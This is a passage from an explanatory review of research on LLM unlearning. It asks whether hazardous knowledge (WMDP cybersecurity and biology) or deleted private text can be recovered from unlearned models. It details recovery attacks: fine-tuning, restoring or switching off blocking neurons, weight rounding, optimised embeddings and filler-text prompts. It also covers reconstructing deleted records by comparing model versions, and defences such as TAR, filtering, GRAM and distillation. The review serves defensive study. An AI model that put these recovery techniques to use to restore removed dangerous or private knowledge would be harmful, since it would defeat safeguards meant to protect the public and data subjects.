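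A developer who has released only the unlearned model and kept the original from leaking can reasonably set these results aside when making a claim about weight holders. The claim still has to cover fine-tuning on ten examples and Deeb and Roger's retraining, because both need only the unlearned model. Keeping the original private also gives less protection if the unlearned model is a variant of an already public model, which may be similar enough to the original to stand in for it. Experiments on exact pairs can't establish how similar it would have to be.

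### Twenty-three published models

Most of these experiments cover a handful of models that the researchers unlearned themselves. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined published models from which others had tried to remove the material behind the WMDP cybersecurity questions. The two did the work in a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic, which published it on 23 November 2026. They conclude that most of the methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it.

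Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento sobre* (2026), a news report on Shone and Dunlap's study, describes tests of 23 models on 1,987 questions. On the standard test, accuracy had fallen towards chance while general performance held up. Shone and Dunlap then compared the probabilities each model gave to the text of each possible answer. In 14 of the 23 models, the right answer still ranked highest on most of the questions that the original model had answered correctly. This is the reverse of the pattern in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, where the multiple-choice letter survived better than the wording.

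The figure of 14 needs some caution. A model that guessed would rank the right answer first about a quarter of the time, so "most" is well above chance. But the right option on a multiple-choice test may also be the most natural text, and the questions were ones the original model could answer. A model that had never read anything about hacking might therefore also beat 25%, and only a reference model could show by how much. The count also treats a model that favours the right answer on 51% of those questions the same as one that favours it on 95%.

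The other nine models may have lost the knowledge, or may retain it in a form this measurement doesn't detect. Ranking four supplied answers is also much easier than writing one. According to Infobae, the study did not test whether any of the models could help someone carry out a cyberattack.

#### Where the knowledge gets blocked

Shone and Dunlap also looked at individual neurons, the units inside a layer that respond to particular inputs. Each neuron adds a fixed set of numbers to the residual stream, scaled by how active it is. According to Infobae, the methods that do best on the standard test work like a backdoor. After unlearning, certain neurons respond 20 to 100 times more strongly to cybersecurity text but stay weak on other text. Their output is noise that disrupts the calculation of an answer. This fits the earlier description of RMU and explains how a method can ruin a model's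 answers on one subject without affecting its general score.

Gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO (a variant of NPO) and TAR (a method meant to resist tampering) seem to work differently. The model appears to compute the answer in its middle layers and suppress it near the end, and the damage extends to other subjects. An attacker with the weights could try to read the answer before it is suppressed, for example by applying the model's final prediction step to an earlier layer, or by training a probe, a simple classifier that picks out the right answer from the activations.

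A probe's failure to recover an answer is weak evidence that the knowledge was removed. Deeb and Roger point out that probes can find only what is present in the activations, not everything that the weights store. Probes on RMU models do poorly, yet people can still jailbreak those models. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (Jang, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) tests eight methods using model outputs, scores for possible next tokens, and probes. RMU and TAR held up well, but adding Hindi filler text before the questions raised ELM's accuracy to 57.3%. RMU's good result is consistent with its collapse under relearning, because none of these three tests changes the weights.

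In some of the 23 models, Shone and Dunlap could recover lost answers by restoring a small group of altered neurons, while restoring randomly chosen ones had almost no effect. The business magazine Inc. Russia reports that the group was a few dozen neurons out of about 460,000 and that the recovery was partial. Their companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that making a model get even one fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. The few dozen neurons are therefore much more likely to be where unlearning blocked access to knowledge stored elsewhere, since so few could hardly store the answers to hundreds of cybersecurity questions.

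Restoring a neuron requires its old values, so this attack also needs the original model. That requirement may protect less than it seems to, because a weight holder could try switching the neuron off instead. A neuron that responds strongly to text about hacking and weakly to everything else should be easy to find by running the unlearned model on both kinds of text and comparing activations. Shone and Dunlap's restoration test doesn't measure whether switching the neuron off would bring back as many answers.

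### Pruning, rounding and optimised inputs

Pruning means switching off neurons or setting weights to zero. Engineers use it to make models smaller and faster, and some unlearning methods use it to remove the parts that seem to hold the unwanted knowledge. Pruning away knowledge doesn't reliably protect against someone who holds the weights. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR)* cites Lo and colleagues, who found that after a concept was pruned, the model could repurpose neurons with similar meanings and quickly relearn it. An attacker can also use pruning to remove the parts of the model that block the knowledge.

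Reducing numerical precision takes even less effort. People often round the weights of a downloaded model so that it fits on a cheaper graphics card, for instance from 16 bits per weight to 4, which leaves only 16 possible values within each scaling group. This may undo unlearning that changed each weight only slightly. If the change is a tenth of the distance between two neighbouring values, about nine weights in ten will round to the same value as they would have without unlearning. The tenth will move by a full step, so rounding makes the update coarser rather than simply erasing it, and the suppressed knowledge may or may not return.

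An ordinary user who rounds the model's weights could therefore undo some unlearning by accident. Rounding requires no forget-set data, training or access to the original model. A developer can check for this in advance by applying common rounding methods and repeating the tests. Unlearning methods that make large changes to a few weights should be less vulnerable to rounding than those that make tiny changes to many.

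The last family of attacks changes the model's input without changing its weights. A model first turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Chat users can choose only among the embeddings of real tokens, but someone who holds the weights can feed in any numbers and use gradients to adjust them until the model produces a chosen output. The attacker needs only the unlearned weights, and the search is far less constrained than GCG's, which has to find actual tokens.

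That freedom makes the results hard to interpret. In Zephyr-7B, the attacker can adjust 4,096 numbers at each position in the prompt. If the search optimises for the correct answer, it may in effect write that answer into the input, and a reference model would then produce it too. An attacker who already has the answer also has nothing to recover. The attack becomes informative when the search uses one group of forgotten facts and the test uses another, as Deeb and Roger did with retraining. If the same optimised input then produces answers that were not used in the search, those answers must have come from the model.

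## Can any removal method withstand someone who holds the weights?

RMU's designers did not claim that it would survive later fine-tuning, but other researchers have tried to protect models whose weights anyone can download. Some train the model to resist later fine-tuning. Others keep hazardous text out of the training data, confine hazardous knowledge to a part of the model that they can delete before release, or copy everything except that knowledge into a new model.

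### Training a model to resist fine-tuning

Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR), which Tamirisa and colleagues introduced in 2024, starts much like RMU, by pushing the model's activations on hazardous text toward random vectors. The second stage rehearses the attack. The developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on hazardous text, as an attacker would, then adjusts the original weights so that the attacked copy would still fail. In outline, this stage minimises

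$$\mathbb{E}_{a}\left[L_{\text{tamper}}(a(\theta))\right]+\lambda L_{\text{retain}}(\theta),$$

where $a(\theta)$ is the model after a simulated attack $a$. The first term is low when the attacked model still can't handle hazardous text, and the second is low when the model has kept its other abilities. Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR against 28 attacks and reported that it resisted up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning.

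Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that, for biosecurity, 20 of those 28 attacks were the same fine-tuning on the same dataset with different settings. The main result was an average over all 28, which is a poor measure of resistance to a weight holder, who can try many attacks and keep the one that works.

Qi and colleagues reran three of the original attacks on the published TAR version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using the original code and running each attack five times with different random seeds. According to the original paper, two of these attacks recovered nothing and the third raised WMDP biology accuracy to about 45%. In the reruns, the best of the five runs exceeded 60% for all three attacks, close to the model's accuracy before TAR.

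They also found why some attempts failed. In the first few steps of fine-tuning, the gradients on the TAR model were enormous, and the resulting weight changes probably broke the model. A routine remedy for unstable training is to start with very small steps. When Qi and colleagues lengthened this warm-up from 30 steps to 100 and gradually reduced the step size afterwards, the attack succeeded consistently. LoRA, the lightweight form of fine-tuning, had already largely broken TAR in the original paper, which did not emphasise the result.

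TAR had not removed the knowledge either. Fine-tuning on the retain set, which should contain none of the hazardous material, also restored most of the accuracy. An earlier version of the TAR model scored near chance on the standard WMDP test, but above 45% when Qi and colleagues put the questions in Llama's usual chat format and read its written answers. A later version fixed this but was oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

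Qi and colleagues want developers to make narrower claims about such defences, but don't conclude that the defences are useless. They compare these narrower claims to the ratings for household safes, such as TL-15, which certifies that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. The comparison is a good one, except that someone with a copy of the weights can work on them for a year without a burglar's risk of being interrupted.

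### Changing the weights that relearning doesn't reach

Two papers from 2026 try to explain why relearning is so easy, and use the explanation to build sturdier methods. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* looks at the directions in which a model's activations vary. A few dominant components account for most of the variation across forget-set text, followed by a long tail of minor ones. Existing unlearning methods mostly change the dominant components, and relearning often reverses more than 90% of that change. In a simplified mathematical model of training, the share reversed along component $k$ after $T$ steps of relearning is about

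$$1-\exp(-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T),$$

where $\sigma_k$ is the spread of the activations along that component and $c$ is a constant. A component with a tenth of the spread therefore needs 100 times as many steps for the same recovery. The paper's method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), removes the dominant components from the activations before computing the unlearning loss, so that training acts mainly on the minor ones.

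The paper tests MCU on Llama-3.1-8B with Deeb and Roger's attack, which retrains the model on some forgotten facts and tests it on others. MCU does little for RMU alone. After the attack, accuracy on the WMDP cybersecurity questions was 54.6% with plain RMU and 53.9% with MCU added, compared with 57.6% for the original model. The best results came from combining MCU with MLP Breaking, which pushes the outputs of certain parts of each layer away from their original values, and CIR, which removes dominant components from the gradient.

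| Questions | Original model | MLP Breaking and CIR, after attack | The same with MCU, after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP cybersecurity | 57.6% | 37.2% | 31.6% |
| WMDP biology | 64.0% | 29.7% | 26.4% |
| Years of historical events | 68.4% | 39.4% | 30.9% |

General knowledge, measured by MMLU, fell by less than two points in all three cases. These results are impressive for a method applied to a finished model, since guessing alone scores 25%, but much of the effect comes from CIR. The paper also emphasises that the cybersecurity score rises little under attack, by 5.7 points with MCU compared with 17.0 without it, but about half of that difference comes from the MCU model's higher score before the attack. TAR also had good results until another group varied the attack, and the MCU paper leaves jailbreak prompts and reduced numerical precision to later work.

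Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, look at individual weights. Siddiqui and colleagues had argued that unlearning lasts better when it moves a model's weights further from their original values. Chen and colleagues object that random damage also moves weights a long way. They score each weight $W_{ij}$ by its importance to the forget set,

$$F_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^{f}}{x_j^{r}+\epsilon},$$

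where $x_j^f$ and $x_j^r$ measure how active the weight's input is on forget-set and retain-set text, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Swapping the two activities gives the importance to the retain set, $R_{ij}$. With $D$ as the squared changes that unlearning made to the weights, the forget-retain alignment gap is

$$\text{FRAG}=\cos(F,D)-\cos(R,D).$$

A high value means that unlearning changed mainly the weights that matter for the forget set. The reasoning is that fine-tuning can barely move a weight whose input is inactive on the training text, so an attacker who trains on other text leaves weights whose inputs are active only on forgotten material almost unchanged.

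Across 30 unlearned models, FRAG was a better predictor than distance of how much an attack would recover, with rank correlations of −0.78 and −0.36. Some of the models were made with Chen and colleagues' own method, forget-retain pruning (FRP), which sets the weights with the most favourable scores to zero. Without those models the correlations were −0.74 and −0.10, so the result doesn't depend on FRAG favouring the method built on it.

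Their TOFU experiments also include a reference model that went through the same attacks, so we can calculate excess recovery. The table shows Llama-3.2-1B after training on forget-set and retain-set text together. Extraction strength ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how much of a forgotten answer the model can complete after seeing only the beginning.

| Model | Extraction strength after attack | Excess recovery | General ability after attack |
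|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.071 | 0 | 0.597 |
| RMU | 0.742 | 0.671 | 0.601 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.401 | 0.330 | 0.598 |
| NPO | 0.331 | 0.260 | 0.600 |
| FRP, sparing retain-set weights | 0.201 | 0.130 | 0.526 |
| FRP, without that restraint | 0.104 | 0.033 | 0.463 |

The attack raised the reference model's extraction strength by only 0.007, so the model learned very little from it. Unrestrained pruning left almost nothing to recover, but it reduced the model's general ability by more than a fifth. On the WMDP cybersecurity questions, FRP lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-14B from 58.3% to 42.9%, and training on retain-set text did not restore it. But 42.9% is still far above chance, and MMLU accuracy fell from 78.8% to 66.8%. The attack also used the kind of text that FRP should withstand best. Chen and colleagues say their argument weakens once the attacker also has forget-set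 data.

### Never teaching the knowledge

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on data without text related to biological threats. They had a language model extract key terms from the 24,453 papers in WMDP's biology forget set. The stronger of their two filters discards any document containing at least two of these terms, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training phase. The weaker filter uses a small classifier in the final training phase to keep flagged documents that only look suspicious. Running that classifier took less than 1% of the training compute, and the filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on general tests.

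When attacked by fine-tuning on the papers in the forget set, for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, models trained on filtered data withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models protected after training. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not change the filtered models' scores on biothreat questions, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a trained model's activations on hazardous text. This suggests that the circuit-broken models still had the hazardous knowledge.

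O'Brien and colleagues tested more carefully than usual. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original WMDP biology questions, so they dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also used a second format that never shows the model the options side by side. One attack, which optimised changes to the activations, worked surprisingly well on multiple choice but failed in the second format. They suspect that it relied on a trick for answering multiple-choice questions.

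A perfectly filtered model is the reference model, so its excess recovery is zero by definition. Anything it gains under attack comes from the attacker's data. Real filters miss some documents. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report mixed results from other studies, including one that found filtering ineffective when applied to gpt-oss, OpenAI's open model. Filtering seems to work better for a whole scientific field than for a narrow topic or a tendency such as toxic language.

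Filtering information out of the training data also doesn't help once someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues had another model write 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking stopped them from using the abstract, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and an abstract together.

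O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can find the right paper could simply read it, so the model adds little. This is convincing for a single fact in a single abstract, but less so for a model that can find and combine dozens of papers for someone who wouldn't understand them. O'Brien and colleagues' models were far too weak to test that case, since they had no chat training and the team stopped once the unfiltered model answered about half of the WMDP biology questions correctly.

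Deep Ignorance also tested training models on documents full of false biology, to give them wrong beliefs instead of only withholding knowledge. This brought no convincing benefit and often raised the filtered models' scores on biothreat questions.

### Keeping the knowledge in a removable part

Filtering produces one model with one fixed set of knowledge, so a developer who also wants a version for vaccine researchers has to train a second model. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) propose gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), a way to get both versions from one training run. Most of them work at the research company AE Studio, which collaborated with Anthropic.

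GRAM adds a few small modules to every layer, one for each sensitive subject. If $E_1$ is the main block of the layer and $E_2,\ldots,E_N$ are the added modules, the output for an input $h$ is

$$h_{\text{out}}=E_1(h)+\sum_{i=2}^{N}m_i\,E_i(h),$$

where $m_i$ is 1 if module $i$ is switched on and 0 if it is off. When the model trains on virology, it uses the main block and the virology module to make predictions. The training always updates the module, but updates the rest of the model only some of the time. On ordinary text, training occasionally switches on a random module, so that the model learns to work well with or without it. Afterwards the developer can delete the virology module and most of the virology should go with it.

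The most realistic test used a model with 800 million parameters, trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, a stand-in for specialised code. With a subject's module deleted, the model did about as badly on that subject as one trained without the data. Roland and colleagues then fine-tuned it on about half a million tokens from the missing subject. GRAM resisted this fine-tuning about as well as filtering did. The same fine-tuning mostly reversed MaxEnt, a method applied after training that makes a model's predictions on forget-set text as uncertain as possible.

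O'Brien and colleagues used about 600 times as much text in their attack. The models and tests differ too much for a direct comparison, but GRAM's results cover only an attacker with very little data. Roland and colleagues acknowledge this, and expect that an attacker with much more data could partly restore even a filtered model.

Roland and colleagues also trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. In the larger models, deleting the virology module had a greater effect and the same attack recovered less, partly because the attack stayed the same size while the training data grew. They report a compute ratio, where 0.5 means that a model predicts virology text as well as an ordinary model of its size did halfway through training. At that point, a large model may already be better at virology than a small one ever will be. An attacker would care about absolute ability, and Roland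 and colleagues caution that by this standard their larger models were still better at the forgotten subjects.

GRAM's clearest advantage appears when the labels are incomplete. When Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half of the training data, the compute ratio on forgotten subjects was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for filtering. According to them, once a module specialises in virology, it also absorbs most of what unlabelled virology text teaches. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) worked on an earlier version of the idea in *Beyond Data Filtering* because labels are expensive and even a little mislabelled text could give a large model dangerous abilities. Roland and colleagues removed labels at random, though, and a filter that consistently overlooks one type of document would be a harder test.

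GRAM works against weight holders only if the developer deletes the modules before anyone else obtains the weights. If a provider instead keeps one complete model and switches modules on for approved customers, anyone who steals that model gets the modules too. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the results as preliminary. The company hasn't used GRAM in any production model and isn't sure it ever will. Nobody yet knows whether the separation survives the further training that turns a model into a chat assistant.

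### Copying the rest into a new model

GRAM and filtering both require a developer to plan before training starts. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) instead start with a finished model. Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Companies already use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their models.

Lee and colleagues first tested whether a model that behaves as though it never learned something also resists relearning it. They trained one small model on English and Korean (the "reference model") and another on English alone (the "oracle"). Then they trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs in both languages until the two behaved almost identically. When they fine-tuned both on Korean text, the formerly bilingual model learned Korean much faster. A model that started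 from random weights and was trained to copy the English-only model learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. They found the same pattern with multiplication and division.

Most tests of unlearning have trouble detecting hidden knowledge. Two models can give almost the same answers while one still retains a great deal of it, and no set of ordinary questions would reveal which one.

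A developer who has a reference model doesn't need to unlearn anything, so Lee and colleagues next used an unlearned model as the teacher. They applied an existing unlearning method, then distilled the result into a student with random weights. The student resisted relearning much better than the teacher, sometimes almost as well as a model trained on filtered data. But the student can only be as good as its teacher. In the arithmetic experiment, the RMU teacher kept 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and still solved 6.8% of the forbidden problems. The MaxEnt teacher kept 80% accuracy and solved 1.3% of the forbidden problems, and its student resisted relearning better than the RMU teacher's student.

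Training a student from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation. The damaged weights are

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}}+\alpha\beta N,$$

where $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its strength and $\alpha$ sets how much of the old model disappears. At $\alpha=0$ nothing changes, and at $\alpha=\beta=1$ the student starts from scratch. The strongest version matched the robustness of retraining on filtered data with 60–80% of the computing. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the original training data, whereas filtering has to sort all of it.

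The main experiments used small models and at most 500 steps of relearning, and they removed abilities with fairly clear boundaries. Korean and English share much less vocabulary than virology and ordinary medicine do, so a teacher model that has unlearned Korean can still teach English very well. Lee and colleagues report that distillation also made unlearning more robust on WMDP, which is closer to what developers need.

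### What it costs to bring the knowledge back

The attacks in these studies range from a few hundred training steps to several hundred million training tokens, so "withstood relearning" can mean very different things.

| Method | Strongest relearning attack | Result | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | 1,000 steps on biology text, repeated with new seeds | Most of the knowledge returned | Depends on unstable training |
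| MCU with MLP Breaking and CIR | Training on 80% of the forgotten facts | 26–32% on the rest, where guessing scores 25% | Reduced precision and jailbreaks |
| FRP | Training on forget-set and retain-set text | Excess recovery of 0.03–0.13 on the 1B model | Damage to general ability |
| Data filtering | 305 million tokens on the subject | Substantial resistance | Information in the prompt |
| GRAM | 0.5 million tokens on the subject | About as good as filtering | Larger attacks, theft of the modules |
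| Distillation after unlearning | 500 steps on the forgotten material | In some cases close to filtering | Larger attacks |

No removal method could withstand an unlimited attack, because a model that can learn can be taught whatever its developer left out, such as virology. Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so protection can only aim to make the attacker's work sufficiently burdensome.

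That suggests a claim about cost. Let $c(M,s)$ be the lowest cost at which an attacker can bring model $M$ to a score of $s$ on the forget set, counting data, computing and expertise. The useful comparison is

$$\rho(s)=\frac{c(M_u,s)}{c(M_{\text{ref}},s)},$$

where $M_u$ is the unlearned model and $M_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model. If the knowledge is gone and the model otherwise learns normally, $\rho$ is about 1, because the attacker has to teach everything again. If unlearning merely suppressed it, $\rho$ is close to 0. TAR aimed in effect for a value above 1, with a model that is harder to teach than one that never knew the subject.

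How hard it is to teach the reference model also matters, and this depends on the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues think that computing is a minor obstacle, because someone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can almost certainly run several thousand. Their own 10,000-step attack took about 17 hours on two graphics cards. They expect good data to be the bottleneck, and estimate that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find experts to help. Creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000. For a *Harry Potter* novel, an attacker only has to buy the book. For someone's private medical records, an outsider may have no source except the model itself, and so could not recover them after complete removal.

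A successful attack sets an upper limit on the effort recovery takes, but a failed attack doesn't set a lower limit, because an easier attack may exist that nobody tried. With TAR, changing the random seed was enough for an attack to succeed.

### When a failed attack proves little

Fabien Roger, who developed the retraining test with Aghyad Deeb, thinks it is hopeless to try to make models hard to fine-tune when an attacker has full access and decent resources. Defending a chatbot against jailbreak prompts is different, in his view, because attackers have to work hard to find one. With fine-tuning, a little effort achieves a lot, and a defender will struggle to patch individual attacks. The experience with TAR supports his view. But his argument doesn't count against filtering, which doesn't try to obstruct learning.

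Roger's pessimism about making models resist fine-tuning is also why he trusts his own test. If nobody can do it, a model that fails to recover forgotten facts after retraining has probably lost them. The same result would be ambiguous if somebody found a way, since the model might still have the facts but block the retraining.

Roger's example is the password lock, which makes a model reveal its knowledge only when the prompt contains the password. If such a lock withstood fine-tuning, it would look like removal by every measure in the table. Roger offers this as a hypothetical, and if he is right about fine-tuning, nobody can build a lock that withstands it.

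Evidence that the weights don't hold the knowledge therefore has to come partly from how the developer made the model. With filtering, the argument is that the model was never trained on the documents, and attacks only check whether the filter missed any. A distilled student learns only from the teacher's outputs on its training text, so it should not inherit a password lock unless the password appeared in that text. GRAM is less clear because, in the 800-million-parameter experiment, about half of the training batches on sensitive subjects also updated the shared weights. With TAR, MCU and FRP, the model did learn the material, so the case for removal depends much more on failed attacks.

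## What can insiders recover, and can unlearning protect against them?

Unlearning changes only the model that a developer releases or serves. The developer usually also has the original checkpoint, the forget set, records of deletion requests, and the unlearning code. What an insider can recover depends mainly on which of these they can access.

### What different insiders hold

An employee with the original checkpoint doesn't need a recovery attack, because that model can still answer questions about the material the developer wanted unlearned. An employee with the forget set can read that material without using a model. Unlearning can't prevent either, so the developer has to delete copies of the checkpoint and forget set or restrict access to them. A forget set of hazardous knowledge is a partial exception, because virology papers are less useful than a model that can explain them. The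 papers become more dangerous when the same employee has the unlearned weights and can retrain the model on them.

Deletion records show an insider what to look for. Au and colleagues needed thousands of questions to work out whom a model had forgotten. A log of deletion requests gives the same information immediately, along with names and dates that make other attacks easier.

The unlearning code contains none of the forgotten knowledge, but it can help someone who also has the weights, for example by showing which layer RMU changed. Among insiders, unlearning helps most against those who have only the deployed weights, such as an engineer who runs the servers. They can do what any other weight holder can.

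Developers have good reasons to keep the other files. According to *TRACE* (2026), a study of attacks on pairs of models, they often keep older versions for audits, for debugging, and to return to if the new model has problems. They may also want to keep the forget-set questions to test whether customers' fine-tuning has brought the knowledge back. A developer can reasonably lock those questions away if they cover hazardous knowledge, but keeping questions about someone's medical records defeats the purpose of the deletion.

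McKinney and colleagues propose storing a weight difference to repair customers' models. This difference needs the same protection as the original checkpoint, because anyone who also has the unlearned weights can subtract one from the other to recover the original model.

A thief who breaks into the archive gains the same advantage as an employee with access to it. A developer can encrypt old checkpoints, require two people to unlock them, and log every use. How well AI companies do this is separate from how well unlearning works, and experiments on unlearning don't measure it because they start by giving the attacker the files.

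### What two versions of a model give away

Some people have access to the model from both before and after unlearning, but not to the forget set. *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes business partners who run their own copy of a developer's model. After honouring a deletion request, the developer sends them updated weights, but they can keep the old ones.

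Such a partner already has the original model, but that model contains a huge amount of text, and nothing in it marks what someone later asked to delete. The partner can identify that text by comparing the original model with the new version. The new version can also help extract text that the original model has only partly memorized.

Suppose a medical model has learned that a patient, Maria Lopez, takes warfarin, and her record is then removed after a deletion request. The table gives each model's probabilities for the next word after "Maria Lopez takes".

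| Next word | Before unlearning | After unlearning | Before² ÷ after | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aspirin | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 22% |
| warfarin | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 62% |
| metformin | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 11% |
| insulin | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 5% |

Both models give aspirin the highest probability, since many patients take it, but only warfarin became less likely after the deletion. Squaring each word's old probability and dividing by its new one ranks warfarin first.

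The calculation comes from Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*. They think of the old model as the new one after it has moved part of the way towards the deleted text, and extend that movement further. If $p_{\text{old}}$ and $p_{\text{new}}$ are the two models' probabilities for the next token, their estimate $q$ for the deleted text is, up to a constant,

$$\log q=\log p_{\text{new}}+w\left(\log p_{\text{old}}-\log p_{\text{new}}\right),$$

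where $w$ sets how far to extend it. The table uses $w=2$.

Very rare words can distort this calculation. A word whose probability fell from one in a million to one in ten trillion would score 10 in the table, far above warfarin. The attack therefore excludes words whose probability under the old model was less than one hundred-thousandth of that of the most likely word.

### Why perfect retraining doesn't prevent this

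Wu and colleagues tested the attack on exact unlearning. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and the smaller Phi-1.5 on a set of texts, then fine-tuned fresh copies of the same pretrained models with a tenth of the texts removed. The attacker saw the first half of each deleted sentence, or the question for TOFU, and had to produce the rest. The table gives the percentage of deleted passages that each attack reproduced in full. MUSE is an unlearning benchmark, and the texts used from it here were BBC news articles.

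| Texts and model | New model only | Old model only | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE, Phi-1.5 | 0.4 | 10.1 | 22.4 |
| MUSE, Llama-2-7B | 1.3 | 38.4 | 43.8 |
| TOFU, Phi-1.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 | 12.0 |
| TOFU, Llama-2-7B | 1.0 | 9.3 | 13.3 |
| WMDP, Phi-1.5 | 0.9 | 6.9 | 19.2 |
| WMDP, Llama-2-7B | 0.6 | 5.0 | 7.5 |

The new models met the guarantee of exact unlearning and revealed almost nothing on their own. But that guarantee doesn't cover what someone can learn by comparing the new model with the old one. Complete deletion makes this comparison more informative, because the deleted data is the main difference between the two models.

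Excess recovery can't detect this problem, because here the unlearned model is the reference model. The fair baseline is the old model alone, which the attacker would have had even without the deletion. Compared with that baseline, deletion let the attacker recover 12 percentage points more of the MUSE passages with Phi-1.5 and 5 points more with Llama-2-7B.

In a simulated medical case, the researchers had a language model invent patient records and gave the attacker details that a deletion record might supply, such as a name, birth date or visit date. The rate of full recovery rose from 14% with the old model alone to 21% with both the old and new models.

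In these experiments, "exact unlearning" means repeating only the fine-tuning, since the researchers didn't retrain either model from scratch. The WMDP texts came from general biology papers in the benchmark's retain set, so those results concern memorised sentences and not hazardous knowledge. The best value of $w$ differed between models, at 2.0 for Phi-1.5 and 1.4 for Llama-2-7B, and an attacker without the deleted text would have to guess that value.

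Wu and colleagues tested two defences. Adding unrelated data to the retraining, up to ten times the size of the forget set, reduced the attack's success only slightly. Adding random noise to each training step worked better. With enough noise, an attacker who compared the old and new models recovered little more than from the old model alone, but the new model also learned hardly anything from the texts it was supposed to keep.

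### Reconstruction without a clue

An attacker who doesn't know how a deleted passage begins can try the method in *TRACE*, which compares the model's first layer before and after unlearning. Each token has its own row of numbers in that layer, and unlearning leaves a row unchanged if its token never appears in the text used for unlearning. The rows that changed therefore give the attacker a list of words that the deleted text probably contained.

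The attack then builds sentences from this list one token at a time. It looks for text that the old model finds natural and the new one finds strange, measured by perplexity. A perplexity of 10 means that a model is about as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The score for a candidate text $x$ is

$$\frac{\text{PPL}_{\text{new}}(x)-\text{PPL}_{\text{old}}(x)}{\text{PPL}_{\text{old}}(x)^{A}},$$

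where $A$ grows with the length of the text. A short opening can therefore score well even if it reads awkwardly, while a longer passage has to make sense.

On Llama-2-7B, with eight deleted texts at a time, the attack reproduced 90% to 96% of the texts in full across six unlearning methods on TOFU and MUSE. The same search reproduced 8% to 38% when it ranked candidates by the old model's perplexity alone. With 128 deleted texts, the full attack recovered more than 70%.

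Rounding the new model's weights to 4 bits had almost no effect on the attack. Pruning half of the weights weakened the attack but also made the forgotten texts much more likely again, partly reversing the unlearning.

The attack was much less successful against retraining, though it still reproduced a few texts exactly. Retraining probably changes the rows for most tokens, which makes the word list less useful. Retraining also lowers the probability of deleted text only to what a model that never saw the text would give. Gradient ascent can push that probability lower, which can itself reveal the deletion. In *To Each (Textual Sequence) Its Own* (2024), a test for recognising training texts identified 60% of the texts chosen for deletion before gradient ascent and 90% afterwards, with no false alarms.

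Du and colleagues found that retraining can reveal more than approximate unlearning methods when the attacker only wants to know whether a text was in the training data. Knowing that someone's text was in a set of patient records, for example, may be enough to harm them. In one test on 64 texts, the attacker compared how well each model predicted a text's label and was allowed one mistake. The attacker correctly identified about 28 texts when the developer had retrained the model, and between 5 and 10 when the developer had used one of four approximate methods. Retraining protected the texts best when the attacker scored the predictions differently, so the ranking depends on the attack.

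They also reconstructed deleted text from the difference in weights, assuming that the attacker knew the unlearning algorithm, which a dishonest employee could leak or the developer might have to disclose to partners. After the developer used gradient ascent to remove one text out of a thousand, the attack recovered about 80% of the text's words from Pythia-1.4b and about 40% from OPT-1.3b. Both are small models, and the researchers had trained them to guess the age or income group of a comment's author.

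The danger to recently added customer or patient data is well supported, but the danger to ordinary training data is still largely a guess. In all three studies of model pairs, the researchers added the text by fine-tuning shortly before deleting it. None of the main experiments tested a passage that a large model had seen once among trillions of words in its original training. *TRACE* also leaves out suppression methods, which would include RMU.

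### Outsiders who saw both versions

An attacker doesn't have to work for the developer to compare the versions of a model from before and after unlearning. People who download an open model often keep old versions, and some will download the new one too. With a hosted model, an attacker may have saved its scores for possible next words before unlearning and can repeat the same prompts afterwards.

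*TRACE* tested a version of this attack that uses only those scores. Without access to the first layer, this version had to search the whole vocabulary. On TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, it reproduced 55% of the deleted texts in full, compared with 76% for the version with access to the weights.

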